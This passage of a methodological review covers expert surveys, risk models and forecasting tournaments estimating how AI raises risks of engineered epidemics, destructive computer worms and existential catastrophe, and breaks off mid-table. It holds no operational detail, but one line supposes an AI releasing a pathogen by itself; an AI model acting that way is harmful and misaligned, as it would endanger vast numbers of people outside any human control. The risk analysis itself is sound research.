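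A bigger difficulty is that a conditional forecast can reflect what the capability indicates about the wider world as well as the harm it causes. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance that AI advances quickly in every field and a 70% chance that it advances slowly. The expert puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.8% in the fast world and 0.1% in the slow one, so the unconditional forecast is 0.31%. The virology result has an 80% chance of occurring in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one, but the AI's virology advice doesn't change anybody's chance of causing an epidemic. If the result occurs, the expert should become 77% confident of living in the fast world and raise the forecast to 0.64%, about double the unconditional figure, even though the capability itself adds no risk.

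This matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to do about the model. In the example, training the model to refuse virology questions would leave the risk at 0.64%. Someone who only wants a warning sign can mostly ignore the problem, because the risk is higher in worlds where the result occurs. The safeguards comparison is less affected because respondents assumed the same AI capability with and without the protections. Even so, if the major economies have agreed to screen DNA orders, governments may also be cooperating well on public health generally, or a near miss may have frightened them into acting. Organisers could reduce the ambiguity by also asking what the risk would be if someone removed the capability and left everything else unchanged.

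The study's estimates suggest that respondents were not thinking only about direct causes. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched expert virologists on a test, and at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With 46 experts the difference may well be noise, but the second condition seems much closer to an epidemic, so one would have expected a clearly higher estimate for it. Perhaps respondents took the test result as a sign that AI was powerful in many other ways, or perhaps they didn't know what the score would mean in practice.

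The institute had partly addressed the second possibility by defining success on the virology test against teams of human experts, which is easier to picture than a percentage score. After the survey, it worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare current models with such teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team. Respondents who misjudged the models' abilities by that much may also have poorly understood what the result would imply.

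The early result also raises doubt about the conditional forecasts. Someone who had answered 0.3% and 1.5%, and then learned only that AI had matched the virologists, should have moved to 1.5%. Yet the median in the Parry and colleagues survey, which the institute carried out after announcing the result, was still 0.3%. The respondents were not the same group, and some may have been counting on safeguards. People may also imagine a milestone as part of a dramatic change in the world, and be less alarmed when it is only a test score in an otherwise ordinary year. Conditional forecasts would then overstate how much people change their minds when the condition comes true. The institute could test this by asking the original 68 respondents the unconditional question again.

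Volunteers may also be more worried than their field as a whole. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity have often chosen the subject because it worries them, and a biologist who thinks the danger is exaggerated may be less willing to answer thirteen hypothetical questions about it. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring because the institute chose them for their accuracy on other subjects. But their answers are not fully independent evidence, since a generalist with no background in virology is likely to rely on what the worried specialists have published.

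### Righetti's risk model

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) raises a broader doubt about the link from capability to harm. It describes access to information as only one part of the chain that leads to an attack, since no harm can occur until somebody makes and releases a biological agent. At the time, it found no detailed model or empirical study of how better information would raise the risk along the whole chain. Its judgment that public language models added little to an internet search applies to the models of 2024, but improvements in the models don't by themselves supply the missing research. Each survey respondent has to make their own assumptions about the rest of the chain, and readers see only the final probability.

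Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research non-profit GovAI, fills the gap with explicit estimates. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The survey covered every human cause but used a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

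Righetti's model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the necessary education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could overcome practical obstacles such as screening and the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The table gives Righetti's central values for the first four factors. Where it gives two values, the second assumes that AI can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack.

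| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For biologists without the AI's help, the product is 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million, or about 0.006 capable attempts a year. Adding the other two groups brings the total to about 0.008. Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the annual risk is about 0.16%. The same calculation with the AI's help gives 1.1%. Righetti's simulations, which vary the factors over their plausible ranges, give 0.15% without the AI's help and 1.05% with it.

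A laboratory trial with science graduates could measure only one change in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% in the second column. That change alone brings the risk to about 0.47%. The other two-thirds of the increase comes from what Righetti calls indirect effects and from the gain among people without science degrees. An AI that can coach graduates would probably help PhDs too, and more people might try if they expected to succeed. These assumptions are sensible, but a reader who accepts the trial's result and rejects them would get less than half of Righetti's final figure.

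The survey and the model also differ in how they account for the severity of an epidemic. In a further scenario, where AI or other tools help to identify more dangerous viruses, Righetti estimates that the annual probability would rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the epidemics would be deadlier. A survey question about only whether deaths will exceed a threshold would miss most of that difference.

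### Case histories against survey answers

Righetti estimated the factors using answers from the institute's survey, interviews and historical comparisons, and gave the historical comparisons more weight when estimating how many people would try. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents, and about half of them seem to have involved someone with a science or engineering degree. Righetti judged that about two attackers in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Righetti also used publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents as a rough guide to how often people try something rare and violent, which gave about 0.1 per million, and settled on an intermediate value of 0.03.

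The survey answers to the same question ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million. With 20 million graduates, the top of that range would mean 2,000 attempts a year, which is hard to reconcile with a historical record of almost none. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and so treated the survey as an upper bound. Experts split into two camps on whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic, and so did superforecasters. Some of those who were nearly certain that one could pointed to past pandemics, but a strain that caused a past pandemic would not necessarily cause a new one today. Righetti gave these answers little weight as well.

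Righetti instead treated the survey as a lower bound on the share of graduates who could obtain the genetic material they would need. The median expert thought that only about 10% would succeed even without mandatory screening, but a large cluster gave much higher figures, and some of them cited private tests of the companies' defences. The question also covered all graduates, whereas the model needed a figure for those skilled enough to make the virus.

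There are good reasons for each of these decisions. Virologists have no special insight into how often people want to cause mass death, and answers to a badly worded question are uninformative even when experts give them. But an analyst who discounts survey answers after seeing them can easily end up near the view they started with. The result would be more convincing if the analyst decided beforehand how much weight to give each kind of evidence, or at least published what the model produces with the survey's own values.

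Historical records are also incomplete, because police may stop a plot without publicising it and some would-be attackers give up before anyone notices. Righetti cites one poison with about eight publicly recorded incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists were confident that more than ten people a year intended to use it, over 30 times the recorded rate. An error of that size in the attempt rate would be larger than most disagreements about AI.

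Righetti's reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates than Righetti, with a median of 0.1% a year without the AI capability and 0.6% with it. Righetti's 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% without the capability and from 0.15% to 13% with it, and the top of the first range is above the central estimate in the second. However, Righetti's estimated sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either estimate, because much of the uncertainty is about how many people would try, which affects both.

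The survey and the model give risks of the same order of magnitude, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Righetti is the second author of the survey paper and used its respondents' answers in the model. The two also measure different things. The survey's experts added 0.95 percentage points for an AI that enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Righetti added 0.9 points for an AI that helped another 10% of science graduates to do so and also helped with planning. The model included smaller epidemics than the survey did, but only those caused by lone attackers. If both used the same definitions, their estimates might differ considerably.

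### Later surveys

The later survey by Parry and colleagues based its conditions on Active Site's laboratory trial instead of a written test. Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of novices with access to AI completed the core tasks, against 5% of those with only the internet. Their median forecast of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk. This fits Righetti's model, in which laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. When respondents were asked to assume that half of the participants completed the tasks, the median was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study for half of non-experts synthesising influenza. Forecasts seem to be more consistent when the conditions describe laboratory performance than when they describe test scores.

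The estimates moved closer together after respondents saw the real trial results and one another's forecasts, and the median fell to 0.2%. Because respondents received both at once, nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from the trial results and how much from conformity.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, produced much higher estimates. Its panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks over the next five years above 10%, even with pragmatic mitigations. The highest headline figure from the 2025 survey, an annual risk of 1.5%, is equivalent to 7.3% over five years.

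Different definitions probably explain much of the difference. The Delphi study combined weapons with cyberattacks, and its examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. Those two thresholds are far apart, since $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,400 deaths at the $8.75 million per life that Righetti takes from American government practice. A cyberattack that killed nobody could count, so the study's figure is weak evidence about epidemics. Parry and colleagues' two thresholds are consistent by the same measure, because the $1 trillion in damage they accepted as an alternative to 100,000 deaths is equivalent to about 114,000 deaths.

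Biological panels also have to limit what they write down. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament answered the questions on catastrophic pathogens without giving reasons, because the organisers feared that written arguments might contain dangerous information. Righetti likewise leaves out some of the reasoning about which viruses could cause an epidemic. This is prudent, but it makes structured elicitation less useful, because outsiders cannot check all the reasoning.

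*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that biological panels include specialists in biological weapons, people who work in biodefence, and biosecurity experts who can interpret test scores. It also recommends calibration training for participants. Biological panels have no record comparable to the decades of breaches and vulnerabilities that experts on cyberattacks can draw on.

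## Expert panels and risk models for AI-enabled cyberattacks

Records of past cyberattacks help experts estimate the risk without AI, but are little help in estimating how much a new AI model would add to it. SaferAI, which develops methods for measuring AI risk, ran two expert panels on that question in 2025.

### SaferAI's pilot

In their pilot of March 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to translate a score on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, into a probability of real-world success. Each problem is listed with the fastest human team's solving time, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five problems with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, participants estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in developing and deploying malware against a large company if it used a language model that could solve problems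 up to that difficulty but no harder. They all started from the 25% baseline, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers.

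In the two-hour workshop, the experts had seven and a half minutes per problem to read a description and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. Their final answers averaged about 28% for the seven-minute problem and 36% for one that had taken 42 minutes. The best models of the time fell between those two levels, so the pilot's estimate for them was 30% to 35%. For a model that could solve even the hardest problems in the benchmark, the estimate was 40% to 65%.

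That range is wide mainly because the experts talked in two separate groups that reached different conclusions. One problem had taken the fastest human team about four hours. Given a model that could solve it, the three remaining members of Group A put the chance of success at 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of Group B said 33%. Group A estimated an average uplift of 33 percentage points over the baseline, and Group B estimated eight.

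Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition problems are too tidy to represent real malware development, which involves many connected difficulties, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. The groups mainly disagreed about whether skill at isolated problems carries over to a messy operation. Murray and colleagues conclude that more competition problems won't settle this, and recommend trials that measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

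In the published answers to the four-hour problem, the groups' averages were 18 points apart before the discussion and 25 points apart afterwards. One member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, closer to the others in that group, while the members of Group B went from 35% and 32% to 33% each. Dalkey's pull of the median would produce this pattern, since each group had a different median. If all five experts had talked together, they might have reported a narrow range in the middle. Five people are too few to prove much, but organisers of larger panels could deliberately split their experts into separate groups, because agreement between groups that have never spoken to each other is better evidence than agreement within one group.

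Some of the disagreement was about the question itself. Experts wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the problem reliably or only once. Several suspected that some problems took a long time to solve because they were tedious. One expert gave a lower estimate for a two-hour problem than for the 42-minute one, reasoning that the technique it required was already well documented. Some participants felt that seeing the problems in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates upwards.

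### Multiplying the factors

Developing malware is only one part of an attack. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published risk models for nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each one multiplies the same four factors as SaferAI's general methodology, here to get an expected annual loss in dollars:

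annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $100,000. The groups then make 10,000 attempts a year, of which 200 succeed, and victims lose $20 million. An attacker has to complete several steps to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Experts estimate each of these chances assuming that the previous step succeeded. If an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, the attacker completes all three 2% of the time.

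If AI raises each of the four factors by 30%, the annual loss becomes 1.3⁴ = 2.86 times as large, or about $57 million. Disagreements between experts multiply in the same way. If a second expert's figure for every factor is twice the first's (400 groups, 100 attempts, 4% and $200,000), the second expert estimates an annual loss of $320 million, 16 times the first expert's estimate.

When a risk model multiplies the answers to four questions, two experts who differ by a factor of two on every question can end up with totals that differ sixteenfold. This happens when the same expert gives the higher answer each time. Experts' answers probably do lean in one direction, because someone who thinks that AI is very useful to criminals will tend to expect more groups, more attempts and more successes. If chance determined which expert gave the higher answer to each question, their totals would be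 equal in three cases out of eight, differ fourfold in four and differ sixteenfold in only one.

Murray and colleagues combine the answers in a way that preserves such leanings. They first turn each expert's best guess and range for each factor into a probability distribution. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible losses. The computer is equally likely to pick any expert, so all experts have the same weight.

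It matters that all the values in a draw come from one person. If a panel consisted of the two experts above, and each were certain of their own figures, sampling one expert at a time would give $20 million half the time and $320 million the other half, for an average of $170 million. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each factor, it would usually combine high answers from one with low answers from the other. The average would fall to about $101 million, and only one draw in eight would match either expert's view, so the panel would appear to favour an intermediate loss that neither expert believes in.

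### The ransomware panel

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, in which organised criminals use ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used language models in place of experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

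Experts had to estimate each of the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which meant up to 50 estimates. Each estimate required IDEA's usual four numbers and written reasons, so an expert could give as many as 200 numbers per round. To reduce the work, the researchers left out any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time. The process can still take weeks or months, which may be why nearly four in five of the experts they approached did not join.

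The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the assumed AI became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, while that about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If attackers succeed 25% of the time without AI, AI can at most quadruple their success rate, but it could multiply the number of attackers by any amount. The panel agreed least about the factors that could raise the total most. These factors are also the hardest to connect to a benchmark, since an AI's ability to solve a competition problem has no obvious bearing on how many people will turn to crime.

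A few very high estimates can then dominate the result. In this panel's combined distribution, the average loss was above the 75th percentile of the simulated losses. The average therefore largely reflects the views of the most worried experts, and anyone who quotes it should also give the median.

Some answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline, as if AI would hinder the attackers, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect of people who know their colleagues disagree with them. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check can't replace seed questions, because an outlier with a narrow range may be right.

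In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected loss was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and list several simplifications. They assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't respond. They also ask experts about average damage, although a few extreme attacks may account for much of the expected loss.

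For harms without precedent, a more important limitation is that the method depends on a baseline. The baseline figures for ransomware come from years of reported attacks, and experts only have to judge how AI would change them. For an attack that nobody currently attempts, the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are both zero, so multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the absolute numbers instead, which Murray and colleagues recognise as a different and harder task. Their method excludes entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack.

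### Worms that destroy data

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for GovAI by Halstead and Righetti (2026), covers attacks that might be catastrophic, unlike ransomware attacks on small businesses. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and the report covers worms that also encrypt, wipe or corrupt the data they reach. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively, and that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion.

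Both attacks used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had leaked less than three months earlier. Once the tools were public, others quickly built worms around them, which suggests that making the tools is the hard part. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", which can take control of widely used software remotely without the victim doing anything. In their report, they ask how much the risk would rise if AI enabled ordinary hackers to make these exploits.

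Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, invited 33 people to a pilot survey. Thirteen superforecasters answered in each of its two waves, but only eight experts answered in the first (July and August 2025) and four in the second (December 2025 and January 2026). Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. In the second wave, they could update their estimates after Anthropic reported on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. Unlike SaferAI's panelists, they could not discuss their answers and then revise them.

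The baseline scenario assumed no further improvement in AI. In the other scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work, and anybody can download the AI and use it without safeguards. In this second scenario, the median expert's probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 rose about 3.5-fold from the baseline, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold, to 15%. Expected damage from all such worms during the year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

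Halstead and Righetti also estimated the risk with a model. They divided potential attackers into five classes and multiplied two probabilities for each: that a typical member of the class could build such a worm, and that at least one member would release it within a year if able. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the five products, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

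They then multiplied this by their own estimate of the damage. The model covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators. It implies that the assumed AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to expected annual damage.

The table gives the estimated chance that at least one member of each class would release a worm within a year if able. The figures for experts and superforecasters are medians from the second wave.

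| | Report's authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading powers such as the US, China and Russia | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead, Righetti and the median respondents in both groups thought it very likely that some hobbyist would release a worm if able, although individual answers went down to almost 0%. The historical record supports the high figures, since low-skilled hackers released many worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security put such attacks out of their reach. The estimates for experienced teams are much further apart. Halstead and Righetti gave a low figure because criminal gangs have reason to avoid police attention. The gang that built the Conficker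 worm never used it for a major attack because it had spread so widely and attracted so much notice. The respondents may have had good reasons for their much higher figures, but without a discussion nobody could compare the arguments.

These differences greatly affect the total. Multiplying the report's median estimates of ability and willingness gives a rough baseline annual chance of an attack of 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Two major attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply about 13% a year. Most of the experts' 38% comes from their view of the leading powers. With the authors' 3% in place of the experts' 35% for those powers, the total would fall to 11%. Only four experts supplied the figure that matters most. The comparison is still a good argument for using a risk model, since a single overall probability from each group would not have revealed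 that they disagreed mainly about how governments behave.

The three groups agreed more closely on what attackers are able to do, partly because Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey where the evidence on ability was ambiguous. Their agreement with the respondents on those points is therefore not independent support.

The model also handles large classes poorly. Once it is nearly certain that somebody in a class is willing, adding more willing people barely changes the willingness figure. Suppose AI gives each lone hacker a 2% chance of being able to build a worm, independently of the others. With five willing hackers, the chance that at least one is able is about 10%. With 500, it is almost 100%. The model assumes everyone in a class is equally capable, so it gives about 2% in both cases. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect a separate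 factor for the number of actors might have been better. The problem is most serious for lone hackers, whose numbers they put at 10,000 to 100,000 and whose abilities the assumed AI would change most.

Respondents also compared unrestricted publication of the AI with two alternatives. Under the first, the developer keeps the model private and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Under the second, selected defenders get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months was enough time for defenders to fix the flaws they found.

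### When AI reaches the assumed capability

AI may reach this capability sooner than the respondents expected. The median expert thought AI would meet the report's elite-exploit condition in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster thought it would do so around 2029 or 2030. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos, which produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now regard both forecasts as conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet their condition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

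Nobody will be able to score the survey's estimates for 2026, because neither of its scenarios occurred. The baseline assumed that AI would stop improving, but it continued to improve. The other scenario assumed a research finding by the end of 2025 that did not appear. Even if AI meets that scenario's condition years before the respondents expected, that will be little evidence of whether their damage estimates were accurate.

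SaferAI's estimates are also out of date. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the Cybench problems. By that autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60%, and the December study used this result as its "state of the art". Its estimates for current AI therefore describe models more than a year old. A model that can write exploits for a real browser as reliably as Mythos could probably solve nearly all the competition problems, so the study's estimates for a saturated benchmark are the better guide to current AI.

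For the pilot, the relevant chance of success is therefore now 40% to 65% instead of 30% to 35%, if the criminals have unrestricted use of such a model. That condition matters because Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. If a saturated model raised the chance from 25% to 50%, but only one criminal group in five could use it freely, the average chance across all groups would be 30%.

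Saturation also limits the mapping from benchmark to risk, because once a model solves every problem, the estimate stops rising, however much more capable the next model is. For this reason, Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that no model had yet saturated, but they would now have to choose harder ones and ask the experts again. A new panel could look at what criminals have done with capable models, whereas the experts of 2025 had to imagine it. That evidence might settle the argument between Groups A and B.

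### Asking for the total instead

Critics of SaferAI's approach doubt that multiplying separate factors is worth the effort. They would show cybersecurity experts a new model, tell them everything it can do and ask directly how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. Their main complaint is that the multiplication leaves out how people react. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will take them up, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Experts can allow for these reactions when they estimate the total damage, but not when they estimate the chance of completing one step.

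These reactions could easily change the result. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%. With the other factors fixed, the annual loss doubles. If the higher profits also attract 50% more groups, the loss rises to three times its original level. If companies instead improve their defences until only 3% of attempts succeed, and no new groups appear, the loss is 50% above its original level. A model with fixed factors can therefore overestimate or underestimate the loss, and the experts' answers would not show which.

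SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. Even then, people interpreted the wording differently, and the researchers worry that experts asked only for a total would unknowingly imagine quite different scenarios. A risk model also shows where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to decide what to defend. But the researchers concede that combining the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. The critics reasonably counter part of this by arguing that if experts agree on every narrow question but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model themselves.

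Breaking up a question helps only if the narrower answers are sufficiently more accurate than a direct answer. Suppose direct estimates of the total are typically wrong by a factor of four. Multiplying four narrower estimates with independent errors will do better only if each is typically wrong by less than a factor of two. If the errors all go in the same direction, each estimate has to be within a factor of about 1.4. That accuracy is hard to achieve for something like the number of criminal groups that AI will attract. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking up a question improves accuracy in some cases, but also that simple models forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce, so they limited their own model to three kinds of factor.

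Direct estimates can also be unreliable. Halstead and Righetti combined the experts' baseline probability of a $10 billion attack with a plausible range of damage and got an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year. The same experts' median estimate of the total damage from all such worms was $15 billion. Smaller and repeated attacks could explain some of the gap, but Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figure implausible because past worms of this kind have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year on average.

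The format of the question probably contributed. Respondents assigned probabilities to bands of damage, and the median expert gave 0.095% to the band from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That probability alone adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion a year to the expected loss, although the band starts at more than six times the largest damage that Halstead and Righetti think feasible. An expert who thought such damage nearly impossible might barely distinguish 0.095% from 0.01%, but answering 0.01% would have cut that contribution by about nine-tenths.

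It therefore seems best to ask for both kinds of estimate, as Halstead and Righetti did, and to have experts explain any large gap between their direct estimate of the total and the total implied by their estimates of each factor. An expert might say that the model ignores how quickly companies would respond, which would be a reason to change the model, or might realise that the direct estimate was careless. The researchers could also test which method is more accurate by trying both on ordinary cybercrime, where reported losses would provide at least a rough answer within a year or two.

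## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels on AI catastrophe

Hardly any of the survey estimates for epidemics and worm attacks will ever be scored against outcomes. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to get round this problem by asking the same people many questions and rewarding accuracy. Some questions concern ordinary developments a year or two ahead, so the organisers soon learn who forecasts well and can look up what those people said about catastrophes.

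The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The institute called it the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because participants could also earn money by persuading one another.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped lead the tournament, describes its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all fields. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning in writing throughout, producing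 more than five million words.

Every participant had to estimate the chance of various catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

Because accuracy is harder to reward when the answer is decades away, the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Forecasters predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and score well if they come close. This directly measures only how well they know one another's opinions. In a summary of the AI forecasts written with the institute, Hadshar cites some evidence that people who are good at this are also accurate about the near future, but notes that nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

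The experts were not a representative sample. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote two comparisons from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger also recalls that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were negligible, and suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

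### The risk estimates

The table gives each group's median estimates for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive. The experts in each row specialize in that risk.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
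| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast implies that one AI catastrophe in four would end in extinction according to the experts, and a little under one in five according to the superforecasters. For engineered pathogens, the same calculation gives one in three for the experts and one in eighty for the superforecasters, so most of that disagreement was about how bad the worst pandemics could get.

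AI experts and superforecasters disagreed partly about timing. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. For catastrophe by 2050, the figures were 5% and 0.73%, a ratio of about seven, and for 2100 the ratio was less than six. Karger reports that the experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060.

The biological figures deserve less weight. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that they come from a separate survey at the end of the tournament, which only seven biorisk experts completed. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They thought an engineered catastrophe more likely than the superforecasters did, yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.2. The institute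 suggests that the experts may not have connected the two estimates, or may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. Some may have rounded a small expected number down to zero.

### What debate changed

Months of argument moved the groups only a little. At the start of the tournament, the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, their estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, because the experts may have been responding to news about AI safety, and people who have debated one another don't provide independent data for a statistical test.

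The exchanges varied in quality. Karger describes one in which an expert cited the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In others, one person pointed out a fact that the other had forgotten, and the other changed their forecast.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement in participants' forecasts puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, since a careful reasoner should be troubled to learn that well-informed people hold a very different view. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but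 not the near future.

The format may also be to blame. One participant remembers waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the reasoning behind the original forecast was forgotten. Another wanted to set up calls, because long comment threads seemed unsuited to such complicated questions. The two explanations would be easier to separate if the organisers had randomly assigned some teams to talk face to face.

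Dalkey's students converged much more readily after seeing little more than a median than the tournament participants did after reading one another's arguments for months. Readers can be fairly sure that the tournament's two groups did not move their forecasts closer together out of politeness. But averaging those forecasts and treating the result as the consensus would be a mistake. Karger warns that the truth may lie outside the range between the two groups' figures, and advises anyone using the forecasts to check whether a decision would be the same with either group's number.

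### Scoring the near-term questions

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts).

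| | Superforecasters | Experts |
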